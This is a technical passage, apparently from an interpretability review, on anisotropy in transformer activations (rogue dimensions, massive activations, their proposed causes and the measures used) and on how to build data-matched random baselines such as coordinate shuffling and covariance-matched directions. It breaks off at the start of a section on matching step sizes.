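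Cosines can still be informative when activations have a large mean. If a coordinate had the same large value in every activation, all the cosines would be high, but the differences between them would still come from the other 767 coordinates. A coordinate that varies a lot is more harmful because it determines which pairs look similar. To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel deleted the top coordinate, recomputed the cosines for the same pairs, and calculated the squared correlation $r^2$ between the old and new values. In GPT-2's last layer, $r^2$ was 0.82, so the top coordinate mostly added a constant. It was only 0.05 in layer 11 of BERT and 0.03 in the last layer of XLNet, so in those layers a single coordinate almost entirely determined which tokens looked alike.

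In GPT-2, $r^2$ fell to 0.23, but only after more than one coordinate was deleted. The paper reports this figure for deleting both three and five coordinates. The two columns agree to three decimals in every transformer layer, so one of them is probably a copying error. In GPT-2's first three layers and in the two sets of word vectors, deleting one coordinate made hardly any difference. In BERT and RoBERTa, $r^2$ was already below 0.6 in layer 2.

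The narrow cone in these models points almost exactly along one or a few coordinate axes, rather than leaning slightly in all coordinates as the phrase suggests. The remaining coordinates have much less of a common direction. After Timkey and van Schijndel deleted five coordinates from each layer, the average cosine never exceeded 0.25. Activations of the same word in different contexts also became clearly more similar to each other than to those of random words, so the rogue dimensions were largely responsible for Ethayarajh's finding that they were not.

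Timkey and van Schijndel conclude that anisotropy is an artifact of the cosine's sensitivity to a few coordinates, not a global property of the space. This is a fair warning about interpreting cosines, but it doesn't justify the isotropic null, which concerns cosines computed in the full space, including the rogue dimensions. An average cosine of 0.25 in 763 dimensions would still be about seven isotropic standard deviations from zero.

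### Massive activations at single tokens

Rogue dimensions are easy to confuse with massive activations. A rogue dimension is a coordinate with an unusual mean or variance across a sample of tokens. A massive activation is a huge value at one coordinate of one token, and it typically occurs at a few special tokens, such as the first. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) treats the two as the same, and cites values in the thousands from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024).

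Rogue dimensions and massive activations often share a coordinate. Timkey and van Schijndel plotted the values of the highest-variance coordinate in each layer and found that tokens at the very start of the input, and full stops, often formed a separate group. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, the average cosine similarity between tokens at the first position was above 0.99. But a coordinate can be rogue without any massive activations, for example if its value is moderately large for every token. We can drop a few special tokens from a sample, but that doesn't work when every token has the large value.

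A small calculation illustrates how much a few tokens can matter. Suppose activations have 4,096 coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, except that the first token of every 128-token sequence has a value of 1,000 in one coordinate. That coordinate's variance is then

$$\frac{1}{128}\cdot\frac{127}{128}\cdot 1{,}000^2 \approx 7{,}750,$$

which is 65% of the total. The participation ratio is 2.3. If we leave out the first tokens, it is 4,096. The average cosine is close to zero either way, because only one pair in about 16,000 consists of two first tokens. So a participation ratio of 2 could describe a cloud that is stretched for all tokens or one that is perfectly round apart from one token in 128, and the two need different baselines. Anyone reporting a participation ratio should state whether the sample included the first token.

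### Token frequency as a cause

Three main explanations account for different parts of anisotropy. The oldest is that some tokens are far more common than others. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, trace this idea to Gao and colleagues' work on likelihood training with tied weights, where the same matrix is used for the input embedding and the unembedding.

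We can see the mechanism in the gradient of the loss. Let $w_k$ be the row of the unembedding matrix for token $k$, $h_t$ the final activation at position $t$, $p_k(t)$ the probability the model gives to token $k$ there, and $y_t$ the token that actually follows. The gradient of the usual log-likelihood loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k} = \sum_t \big(p_k(t) - \mathbf{1}[y_t = k]\big)\, h_t.$$

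Training moves $w_k$ against this gradient. When token $k$ occurs, the second term pulls $w_k$ towards the activation that preceded it. A rare token almost never occurs, so nearly every update pushes $w_k$ away from a weighted average of the activations. These updates push the rows of all the rare tokens in roughly the same direction, which gives them a large common component. With tied weights, this component is also in the vectors that enter the first layer.

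Bernas and colleagues studied how token frequency relates to the movement of embeddings in three families of models, Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT. They followed each token's embedding over the later checkpoints of training and measured its average distance from its own mean position. In Pythia and SmolLM2, which predict the next token, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between distance and log frequency. In EuroBERT, which fills in masked words, the correlation was −0.2 for the smaller model and about +0.1 for the larger. They suggest that EuroBERT's masking objective and its deliberately balanced mix of languages may have weakened the effect.

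This is evidence that frequency affects embeddings, but only indirect evidence about anisotropy, because it concerns how one token's embedding moves during training, not how activations are spread in a finished model. A correlation of −0.5 also leaves three quarters of the variance unexplained.

### The Adam optimizer and coordinate alignment

Frequency might explain why activations share a direction, but it doesn't explain why that direction would lie along a coordinate axis. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examines this question. Every component reads from the residual stream and writes to it through a learned matrix. If we rotated the stream and adjusted every matrix to match, the model would compute the same function. The coordinates should therefore have no special status, and a large feature should be spread over all of them, with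 about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length in each.

The team at Anthropic checked this in a 200-million-parameter model with $d = 1{,}280$. They counted values with magnitude above 6 as outliers, and found that a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with outliers. They also measured kurtosis, which is larger for distributions with heavier tails. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look like draws from a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. The measured kurtosis was far higher, and it dropped to almost exactly 3 after they applied a random rotation.

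They then tested possible causes. One was LayerNorm, a rescaling step that treats coordinates individually. The heavy tails remained when they replaced it with a version that works identically in any rotated coordinates. Another was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Rotating a trained model's weights barely changed its loss. New models trained with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers also learned as well as the original, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that training needs the coordinate axes for numerical reasons.

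When all layers of the rotated models used the same rotation, the residual stream had a kurtosis of about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. The tails almost disappeared when each layer had its own rotation, so the alignment seems to build up because many layers use the same axes.

That left Adam, the standard optimizer, as the most likely cause. Adam scales the update to each weight by a running estimate of that weight's own gradients, so it treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Elhage and colleagues identified Adam by elimination and say they haven't proved it is the cause, since some other mechanism might also be involved.

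Even if the experiments are right, Adam explains only why the large directions align with the coordinate axes. A rotation leaves every cosine and every eigenvalue of the covariance unchanged, so a model trained with rotated axes could have no rogue dimensions and a kurtosis of 3, but the same average cosine and participation ratio as before. Its large directions would be harder to spot in a list of coordinates. The isotropic null fails whether or not those directions are aligned with the axes.

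### Is self-attention responsible?

In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024) observed anisotropy in transformers trained on data other than text, where rare words cannot be the cause. Machina and Mercer (2024) disagreed in *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers*, citing the larger Pythia models, whose embeddings they found to be close to isotropic.

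More recent measurements support part of each position. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) reports the effective rank of activations, another way to count the directions in use. In models trained with Adam, the average over 12 layers is 11.1 for GPT-2 but only 1.9 for the image transformer ViT-S, so token frequency can't be the whole explanation.

On the other hand, Parupudi measured an average cosine of 0.02 between random sentences in all-MiniLM-L6, a small transformer trained to produce sentence embeddings. This model also uses self-attention, so self-attention can't make anisotropy unavoidable, at least in a model's output. Self-attention may still favour anisotropy when nothing in training counteracts it, and earlier layers may be anisotropic even if the output isn't. Parupudi's average cosine for Pythia-410M is 0.58, so Machina and Mercer's counterexample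 doesn't extend to the smaller Pythia models.

### Values in current models

Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, measured 21 models from five families, using the same sentences in ten languages. They recorded the number of principal components (eigenvectors of the covariance, largest first) needed to cover 98% of the variance, with a minimum of two, and the average cosine between random activations. The figures below are for the layer of each model where a measure of similarity between languages peaks.

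| Model | Layer | Width | Average cosine | Components for 98% of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-560M | 10 | 1,024 | 0.86 | 20 |
| BLOOM-7.1B | 16 | 4,096 | 0.95 | 2 |
| XGLM-4.5B | 19 | 2,048 | 0.90 | 1,702 |
| OPT-6.7B | 19 | 4,096 | 0.99 | 3,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14 | 4,096 | 0.99 | 2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 10 | 2,048 | 0.99 | 2 |

OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B are equally anisotropic by average cosine, and before centering the chance level is 0.99 in both. After centering, the variance in OPT-6.7B extends over thousands of directions, while in Qwen3-8B at most two directions hold 98% of it. The participation ratio in Qwen3-8B therefore can't be higher than about 2.1, and a typical chance cosine is very large. Reblitz-Richardson's ratio of 1.0 for Qwen2.5-7B is consistent with this.

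Massive activations might explain the result in Qwen3-8B. Holmström and colleagues trained probes to identify a token's language. In the layers where two components account for 98% of the variance, a probe restricted to those components did no better than chance. We would expect this if the two components mostly separated a few special tokens from all the others. Breaking down the variance by token position would show whether they do.

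The values also change with depth. In BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, the average cosine rises quickly in the early layers, stays high through the middle and drops sharply in the last two layers. In XGLM-4.5B, it dips to 0.57 in the middle. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) reports participation ratios by layer for models trained from scratch with the same size and layout as GPT-2 ($d = 768$). In the five that trained successfully, the ratio fell to roughly ten in the middle layers and rose to seventy or more in the last layer. By the $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$ rule, a typical chance cosine is about 0.32 in the middle layers and at most 0.12 in the last. The isotropic null gives 0.036 for both.

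In the older models, the last layers were often the most anisotropic. Timkey and van Schijndel found average cosines of 0.46 to 0.64 in GPT-2's layers 1 to 11 and 0.89 in layer 12. Across models, then, late layers are not reliably more or less anisotropic than earlier ones.

Models trained on code are also anisotropic. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), the average cosine between unrelated pieces of code stays above 0.74 at every layer of CodeLlama and above 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder. Part of this similarity may come from the inputs, because two unrelated programs have more in common than two unrelated sentences.

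*Kronecker Embeddings* reports the largest contrast between models. It compared the embedding spaces of six recent large models and found GPT-OSS-120B about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model. A ratio that large depends heavily on the measure used. It is very unlikely to be a ratio of average cosines, because a cosine can't exceed 1, so the second model's average would have to be below 0.017.

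Further training can also change how many components account for most of the variance. In BLOOM-560M, 20 components account for 98% of the variance at the layer in the table. Holmström and colleagues found that two were enough at the corresponding layer after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. A baseline measured on a base model therefore may not apply to its chat version.

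### Do newer optimizers and attention designs help?

If Adam causes rogue dimensions by treating coordinates individually, an optimizer that doesn't do this should produce fewer. Muon is the obvious candidate because it adjusts each weight matrix as a whole. It makes the update about equally strong in all its directions, so it doesn't treat the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

*NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026) compared three optimizers on GPT-2 models with 350 million parameters, measuring participation ratios inside the feed-forward networks before and after the nonlinearity. With AdamW, the variance in the early layers was concentrated in a few directions before the nonlinearity, which then partly spread it out again. With Muon, the ratio before the nonlinearity was the highest in almost all layers, so the nonlinearity had much less concentration to undo. Dion, a related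 optimizer, had ratios between those of AdamW and Muon. The model trained with Muon also predicted text best, followed by Dion and then AdamW.

The improvement looks modest in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. Muon raises GPT-2's average effective rank from 11.1 to 16.0, but the ten largest directions still hold 83% of the energy, compared with 86% under Adam. An isotropic baseline would be badly wrong for either model. These experiments measure how many directions the activations use, not whether the large ones lie along coordinate axes, so they are consistent with Elhage and colleagues' suspicion of Adam but don't test it.

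Jha and Reagen compared GPT-2 models with and without rotary position encoding, which encodes word order by rotating the vectors that attention compares. The participation ratio declined in the middle and deep layers without rotary encoding, but not with it. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error) was also lower with rotary encoding, at 15.2 instead of 16.8. So the design of attention affects the spread of variance. But this participation ratio was measured inside the feed-forward networks, which have their own hidden coordinates, and studying directions in the residual stream requires a ratio measured there.

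### Why the measures disagree

These studies use several different numbers to describe anisotropy, and a model can look isotropic by one and highly anisotropic by another. Parupudi computed four of them for the same 19 encoders, which here means any model used to turn a sentence into a single vector. A selection:

| Encoder | Average cosine | Participation ratio ÷ width | IsoScore | Largest coordinate's share of variance |
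|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.996 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.572 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 15% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.466 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 3.2% |
| BERT-base | 0.549 | 0.065 | 0.064 | 1.5% |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.2% |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 0.371 | 0.370 | 0.4% |

GPT-2 is anisotropic by every measure. E5-large, a model trained for comparing texts, has a higher average cosine than Qwen2.5-7B but uses a far larger fraction of its dimensions. The average cosine mainly reflects the offset, which is large in E5-large, but the model's activations are well spread around their mean. After centering, a typical chance cosine is about 0.09 in E5-large and roughly 0.4 in Qwen2.5-7B, so E5-large is much closer to isotropic despite its higher average cosine before centering.

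IsoScore comes from Rudman and colleagues (2022), who designed it to measure how evenly a cloud fills the space. The two middle columns agree so well because they contain the same information. If we substitute the covariance eigenvalues into the definition of IsoScore and simplify, it reduces to

$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\mathrm{PR} - 1}{d - 1}.$$

In Parupudi's full table, it differs from the participation ratio divided by $d$ by at most 0.002, so agreement between the two measures is not independent confirmation of either.

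The largest coordinate's share is the only one of the four measures that depends on the axes. The stretched cloud from the earlier example has variance 100 in one direction and 1 in each of the other 999. If the long axis is a coordinate axis, the largest coordinate holds 9% of the variance. After a random rotation it holds about 0.2%, and the participation ratio is 110 in both cases. Mistral-7B may be a real example. Its participation ratio of about 16 requires some direction to hold at least 5% of the variance, but no coordinate holds more than 3.2%. The share also misses a coordinate that is far from zero but nearly constant, which the average cosine would pick up.

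We can't infer the participation ratio from a component count either. The stretched cloud has a participation ratio of 110, but covering 98% of its variance takes 979 of its 1,000 components. The count depends on the many small eigenvalues, while the participation ratio depends on the few large ones. A single strong direction could therefore lower the participation ratio a lot without changing the count much, so we can't determine OPT-6.7B's chance level after centering from its 3,477 components alone.

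Reported cosines also depend on the sample and the pooling. The average cosine in GPT-2's last layer is 0.89 for individual tokens in Timkey and van Schijndel's data and 0.996 for sentences in Parupudi's. Sentences should have the higher average, because averaging a sentence's tokens shrinks their variation but leaves the shared offset unchanged.

The best measure depends on what we want to predict. Parupudi studied when cosine similarity is worse at judging whether two sentences mean the same than metrics based on the ranks of the coordinates or the absolute differences between them. The advantage of those metrics had a correlation of 0.95 with the largest coordinate's share, 0.69 with the average cosine, and about 0.55 with IsoScore and the participation ratio. The lead of the largest coordinate's share depends partly on GPT-2, an extreme case, and is smaller for rank correlations. To predict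 chance cosines, in theory we need the average cosine if the vectors include the offset and the participation ratio if they don't. The largest coordinate's share is useful for finding the source of a problem, but we can't calculate a chance level from it.

### What anisotropy doesn't reveal about function

A direction's share of the variance doesn't show how much a model's predictions depend on it. Timkey and van Schijndel set single coordinates to zero in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, and found that removing the ones that dominated the cosine had almost no effect on the models' predictions. This was true in XLNet even though deleting the coordinate with a mean of 180 removes nearly all of the activation's length. The mismatch was milder in BERT, and *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva et al., 2021) found outlier dimensions whose removal damages that model. We therefore have to intervene on a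 rogue dimension to find out whether it is important.

Information can also sit in directions with very little variance. In the layers where Holmström and colleagues could not identify a token's language from the top two components, a probe on the remaining 2% of the variance identified it with 96 to 99% accuracy. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 are among the most anisotropic families in that comparison, and they were also the best at carrying a skill learned in English over to other languages, so anisotropy is not a sign of a bad model.

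Some evidence links higher participation ratios to better models. Jha and Reagen report correlations of −0.97 or stronger between the ratio before the nonlinearity and the loss during training. But the loss falls steadily during training, so almost anything else that changes steadily will correlate with it. Oskin's evidence is more direct because he changed the training itself. He pushed every layer's activations towards the directions that the unembedding matrix reads, and the effective number of dimensions in the earlier layers fell from about 25 to 14. But perplexity and the scores on two language benchmarks stayed within the range of the ordinary models.

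## Random baselines built from the data

To get a null that reflects how a model's activations are spread, we can record $n$ activations at one layer, $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and build random directions out of them. Their average is $\bar{x}$ and their sample covariance is

$$S = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_i-\bar{x})^\top.$$

A data-matched null scrambles these activations enough to remove the effect being tested but keeps their other properties. There are at least six ways to scramble them, and which to use depends on what we want to rule out.

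### Shuffling each coordinate

1. Write the activations as the rows of a table with $n$ rows and $d$ columns.
2. Shuffle the entries of each column, using a separate random order for every column.
3. Treat each row of the shuffled table as an activation, and compute directions and statistics from the rows exactly as for the real data.

Each column holds the same numbers as before, so every coordinate keeps its mean, variance and extreme values, and rogue dimensions remain. But each row now mixes numbers from unrelated tokens. This removes correlations between coordinates, apart from small ones due to chance, and clusters that involve several coordinates.

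The effect of coordinate shuffling depends on whether the high-variance directions line up with the coordinate axes. The stretched cloud from earlier has variance 100 in one direction and 1 in the other 999. Shuffling leaves its participation ratio at 110 if the long direction is a coordinate axis. If the long direction is instead a random mixture of all the coordinates, shuffling raises the ratio to about 984, so the supposedly data-matched null is almost isotropic. Coordinate shuffling might therefore be adequate for GPT-2, where a single coordinate dominates, but probably not for Mistral-7B, where none does.

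### Shuffling labels or pairings

1. Pool the activations from the two sets of prompts that define a contrastive direction.
2. Hand out the labels again at random, keeping the size of each set.
3. Recompute the difference between the two means, and repeat every later step of the analysis with it.

Shuffling the concept labels breaks the link between activation and concept but preserves the activations' mean, covariance and clusters. If each prompt supplies several tokens, they should all get the same shuffled label, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and treating them as independent would make the null distribution too narrow.

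Shuffling pairings doesn't change a contrastive direction, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, whichever positive prompt we pair with whichever negative one. It's useful when the statistic compares matched items. For example, Zeng and colleagues compared each concept's text direction with its image direction. Comparing each text direction with the image directions of other concepts would give a null for that test, with $k(k-1)$ mismatched pairs for $k$ concepts.

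### Covariance-matched directions

1. Compute $S$.
2. Find a matrix $L$ with $LL^\top = S$. The Cholesky factor, which has zeros above the diagonal, is one choice. Another is $U\Lambda^{1/2}$, where the columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of $S$ and $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues.
3. Draw $d$ independent standard normal numbers $z$ and compute $a = Lz$.
4. Divide $a$ by its length.

The covariance of $a$ before the last step is $L\,\mathbb{E}[zz^\top]L^\top = LL^\top = S$, as intended. When $d$ is large we can skip the $d \times d$ matrix altogether and take a random weighted sum of the centered activations,

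$$a = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}),$$

with one standard normal weight per activation. Given the sample, this also has covariance $S$.

Covariance-matched directions preserve all the variances and correlations of real activations, but not structure that a covariance doesn't describe, such as clusters and heavy tails. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) give this as a reason to doubt the baseline, since real activations are probably more clustered than samples from a normal distribution. They produce each direction by generating two artificial activations with the mean and covariance of real ones and subtracting one from the other. The mean cancels, and the resulting directions have the same distribution as those from the four steps above.

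### An example with four activations

Suppose we have four activations with three coordinates each:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 120 & 7 & 5\\ 80 & 1 & 5\\ 80 & -1 & -5\\ 120 & -7 & -5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad S = \begin{pmatrix} 400 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 25 & 20\\ 0 & 20 & 25\end{pmatrix}.$$

(We divided by 4 instead of 3 to keep the numbers round.) The first coordinate is a rogue dimension, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. The other two each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5, and their correlation is 0.8.

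One coordinate shuffle gives the rows $(120, -1, 5)$, $(80, 7, -5)$, $(80, -7, 5)$ and $(120, 1, -5)$. The first coordinate still has a mean of 100 and a variance of 400, but the covariance between the other two has changed from 20 to −20. Over all possible shuffles, that covariance averages exactly zero, and with thousands of rows it would be close to zero for nearly every shuffle.

For covariance-matched directions, the Cholesky factor is

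$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 0 & 0\\ 0 & 5 & 0\\ 0 & 4 & 3\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the normal draws are $z = (0.5, 1, 1)$, then $a = (10, 5, 7)$, and scaling to length one gives $(0.76, 0.38, 0.53)$. The second and third coordinates of $a$ both contain $z_2$, multiplied by 5 and by 4, which restores the covariance of 20. The offset of 100 is missing because we have not added $\bar{x}$.

The lost correlation affects the variance along directions that combine the last two coordinates. The real data have variance 45 along $(0, 1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and 5 along $(0, 1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The shuffled data have an average variance of 25 along both, so coordinate shuffling makes the chance level too low for a probe along the first direction and too high for one along the second.

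### Random-difference directions

1. Pick two activations at random from different texts.
2. Subtract one from the other.
3. Repeat, and average as many differences as went into the contrastive direction under test.
4. Divide the average by its length.

Building a random baseline from differences between pairs of activations doesn't require a covariance matrix, because the differences inherit the activations' covariance. Single differences also preserve cluster structure, because each connects two real activations. Averaging many differences gradually smooths that structure away.

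Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, built 40 such directions, each from $P = 30$ random pairs among 10,000 short pieces of web text:

$$v = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{i=1}^{P}\big(a(s_i) - a(s_i')\big),$$

where $a(s)$ is the activation for text $s$. They regard this as their strictest baseline, on the grounds that it differs from a contrastive direction only in lacking a shared concept. That is a little too strong. Their contrastive prompts come in pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", which differ in one word, whereas two random pieces of web text differ in topic, wording and much else. Random differences therefore vary along many directions that cancel within matched pairs.

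When the experiment perturbs an activation $x$, the random difference shouldn't include $x$ itself. Lee and Heimersheim point out this flaw in earlier work by Heimersheim and Mendel, which moved each activation towards another random one. The direction $y - x$ contains $-x$, so the step partly erases the original activation. If the offset accounts for a fraction $f$ of the average squared length, the cosine between $x$ and $y - x$ is about

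$$-\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{2}},$$

which is −0.5 for $f = 0.5$. Sparse autoencoder directions and most other directions under test have no such built-in component. Taking the difference between two other activations brings the expected cosine with $x$ to zero.

### Flipping the signs of paired differences

1. For each matched pair of prompts, compute the difference $d_i$ between the positive and the negative activation.
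2. Toss a fair coin for each pair, and set $\epsilon_i$ to 1 or −1.
3. Compute the average $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \epsilon_i d_i$ over the $n$ pairs.
4. Divide by its length, or rescale the vector in whatever way the experiment requires.

Flipping the sign of a pair's difference swaps the labels within that pair, so this baseline shuffles labels but keeps the pairs intact. Whatever the two prompts in a pair share still cancels. Each difference keeps its length and the line it lies on, and the flips remove only the consistency of direction across pairs.

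Luo and colleagues use this null for steering vectors and state that it requires each difference to be equally likely to be $d_i$ or $-d_i$ if the concept has no effect. Careless prompt writing can break this condition. If the positive prompt in every pair is also the longer one, the differences will point in similar directions whether or not the concept has an effect, and the test will detect the difference in length.

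### Rotating the eigenvectors

1. Compute the eigenvalues of $S$ and put them in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$.
2. Draw a random rotation $Q$, for example by making the columns of a matrix of independent normal numbers perpendicular and of length one.
3. Generate all the vectors that the analysis needs as $Q\Lambda^{1/2}z$, using the same $Q$ for every vector and a fresh $z$ for each.
4. Draw a new $Q$ only when repeating the whole analysis.

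Applying the same random rotation to every vector keeps the cloud's shape but points it in a random direction. If we drew a new rotation for each vector, each would be equally likely to point anywhere, which is the isotropic null. Rotating two vectors together doesn't change the angle between them, so their typical cosine is still $1/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}$, as for covariance-matched directions. The typical cosine between a rotated vector and a direction fixed in advance is only $1/\sqrt{d}$.

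This null therefore suits tests of whether a cloud's long axes line up with something outside it, such as the coordinate axes, the rows of the unembedding matrix or the long axes at another layer. Elhage and colleagues used a version of it in their kurtosis test, but they rotated the activations themselves, which also preserves clusters.

### What each procedure keeps

| Procedure | Mean | Per-coordinate variance | Full covariance | Clustering | Concept information |
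|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic draws | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Coordinate shuffling | Kept | Kept | Lost | Lost | Only its effect on single coordinates |
| Label shuffling | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Labels lost, variance kept |
| Covariance-matched directions | Lost unless added back | Kept | Kept | Lost | Labels lost, variance kept |
| Random-difference directions | Cancels | Kept | Kept | Fades with averaging | Labels lost, variance kept |
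| Sign flipping | Cancels | Kept for the paired differences | Kept for the paired differences | Fades with averaging | Sign lost, axis kept |
| Eigenvector rotation | Lost unless added back | Lost | Only the eigenvalues | Lost | Lost |

If a random baseline keeps the data's variance and a concept makes activations vary along some direction, the random directions will tend to align with that direction, even though the baseline uses no labels.

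### The precedent in neuroscience

Neuroscientists faced the same choice of baseline when they began to treat the firing rates of many neurons at a given moment as a point in a high-dimensional space, with one coordinate per neuron. In *Reorganization between preparatory and movement population responses in motor cortex*, Elsayed, Lara and colleagues (2016) recorded 127 neurons in one monkey and 98 in another while the animals waited for a signal and then reached for a target. They asked whether neural activity uses the same directions in this space during preparation and movement.

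They took the top ten principal components of each period and calculated an alignment index. It divides the preparatory variance captured by the ten movement components by the most that any ten dimensions could capture:

$$\text{alignment index} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\big(D_{\text{move}}^\top\, C_{\text{prep}}\, D_{\text{move}}\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sigma_i}.$$

Here the columns of $D_{\text{move}}$ are the movement components, $C_{\text{prep}}$ is the covariance during preparation, and $\sigma_i$ are its largest eigenvalues. The index is 1 if the two sets of dimensions coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In both monkeys it was close to 0.

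A low index is unremarkable against an isotropic baseline, because ten random directions in 127 dimensions capture only about 8% of the variance on average. But the firing rates vary more along some directions than others. Elsayed and colleagues drew 10,000 random subspaces according to the covariance of the recordings, and the index for these was significantly higher than the real one ($p < 0.001$), so the two periods overlap less than chance would predict. An isotropic baseline therefore makes dissimilarity look less unusual than it is, in addition to exaggerating similarity.

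Elsayed and colleagues also tested whether the preparatory state predicts the later movement state, using a different null. They fitted a linear map from one to the other and compared the fit with 1,000 fits in which they had shuffled each row of the preparatory data independently across the reaching conditions. This coordinate shuffling keeps the range of values in each dimension but destroys the correspondence between preparation and movement that they were testing.

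Later work extended the random-subspace comparison to models. In *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution*, the alignment index is far below the random level in both recordings and a network model of motor cortex.

Neuroscientists have asked whether the structure reported in neural population activity is just a byproduct of simpler correlations across time, neurons and experimental conditions. A null model that tests this must keep all of these correlations and randomize everything else. Language model activations are also correlated from one token to the next. Covariance-matched directions ignore this because they treat each activation as an independent draw.

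### Which question each null answers

To test whether a contrastive direction reflects its concept at all, we should compare it with directions from other labellings of the same prompts, made by shuffling labels for unpaired prompts and flipping signs for paired ones. Covariance-matched and random-difference directions test more broadly whether the direction is more influential, or more similar to another direction, than a typical direction along which the activations vary.

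Coordinate shuffling tests whether the distributions of individual coordinates are enough to explain a result. For instance, it would reproduce the high average cosine between random words in GPT-2 almost exactly, because shuffling preserves their shared offset.

The isotropic null also has legitimate uses. It is the right reference for testing whether a cloud is isotropic in the first place. It is also right for averaging a quantity over all directions, as Wang and colleagues did with the sensitivity of the loss, or for measuring robustness to noise that really does have no preferred direction. And it's usually right for untrained weights, which most training code draws independently from a symmetric distribution, so it can show whether training has aligned a weight vector with some fixed direction. (A randomly initialized network extends the idea to a whole model.)

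Using several baselines is often more informative than using one. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim used both isotropic and random-difference directions. Neither kind of direction is chosen to represent a concept, so any gap between the two baselines must come from how the activations are spread.

### Which activations to use

The sample used to compute $S$ should come from the same layer as the directions under test and, as far as possible, from the same token position and kind of text. Reblitz-Richardson measured participation ratios that differed by a factor of almost three between positions in one model, so a covariance computed from the middle of web pages might poorly describe activations at the last token of a chat prompt.

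Matching the sample more closely isn't always better, though. Elsayed and colleagues estimated their covariance from all times in the task, so their null describes the whole space that the neurons use. Had they used only the preparatory period, the random subspaces would have fallen mostly in the preparatory dimensions, and almost any movement activity would have looked unusually separate by comparison. They also rescaled each neuron by its range of firing rates, which stopped the most active neurons from dominating. Such choices change $S$, so the description of the null should include them.

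The first token of a sequence needs separate treatment because of massive activations. In the earlier example, one token in 128 had a value of 1,000 in one of 4,096 coordinates. That coordinate has a standard deviation of about 88, while the rest of the vector typically has a length of 64. Nearly half of all covariance-matched directions would therefore have an absolute cosine above 0.7 with that coordinate's axis. By contrast, only about one in 64 single random differences involves a first token. If we average 30 differences at a time, about 37% of the averages include a first token and have an absolute cosine of about 0.9 with the axis. The remaining 63% are practically isotropic.

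These three nulls give different results even though they come from the same data. If the directions under test don't come from first tokens, it's best to leave first tokens out of the sample. The three nulls then give similar results. Luo and colleagues avoid the problem by taking their paired activations from the last token of each prompt.

### How many samples the covariance needs

A $d \times d$ covariance matrix has about $d^2/2$ separate entries, or 8 million for $d = 4{,}096$, which suggests that we need an enormous sample. For chance cosines we don't. Under the elliptical model, the participation ratio computed from $n$ independent activations, $\widehat{\mathrm{PR}}$, is related to the true one by

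$$\frac{1}{\widehat{\mathrm{PR}}} \approx \frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}} + \frac{1}{n}.$$

A small sample makes the activations look more anisotropic than they are, which raises the estimated chance cosine and makes the null too strict. With $n = 10\,\mathrm{PR}$ activations, where $\mathrm{PR}$ is the participation ratio, the estimate is about 5% too high. That means 150 activations if the participation ratio is 15 and 10,000 if it is 1,000, whatever the width of the model. Estimating the variance along one fixed direction also takes few activations. The relative standard error is $\sqrt{2/n}$, or 10% with 200 activations, provided that we didn't use the same activations to choose the direction.

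Estimating the small eigenvalues accurately takes many samples. If $n$ is no larger than $d$, some of the estimated eigenvalues are zero and the usual Cholesky routine fails, though the eigenvector version and the weighted sum still work. With ten samples per dimension, a perfectly isotropic cloud gives estimated eigenvalues from about 0.47 to 1.73 times the true value. With a hundred samples per dimension, or about 410,000 activations for $d = 4{,}096$, the range is 0.81 to 1.21. These errors hardly change a covariance-matched direction, which depends mostly on the large eigenvalues, but they matter a great deal for whitening, which divides by the small ones.

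These counts assume independent activations, but tokens from the same text aren't independent. Lee and Heimersheim used about 2 million GPT-2 tokens from 16,000 sequences. Even if each sequence counted as only one independent activation, they would have 21 per dimension. They also repeated their main comparison of baselines with 15 million tokens and got the same result. With less data, we can split the texts in half, build the null from each half and check whether the chance levels agree.

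### Matching the size of the step

When an experiment adds a direction to an activation, it has to add the random directions at a comparable strength, which can be defined in more than one way.

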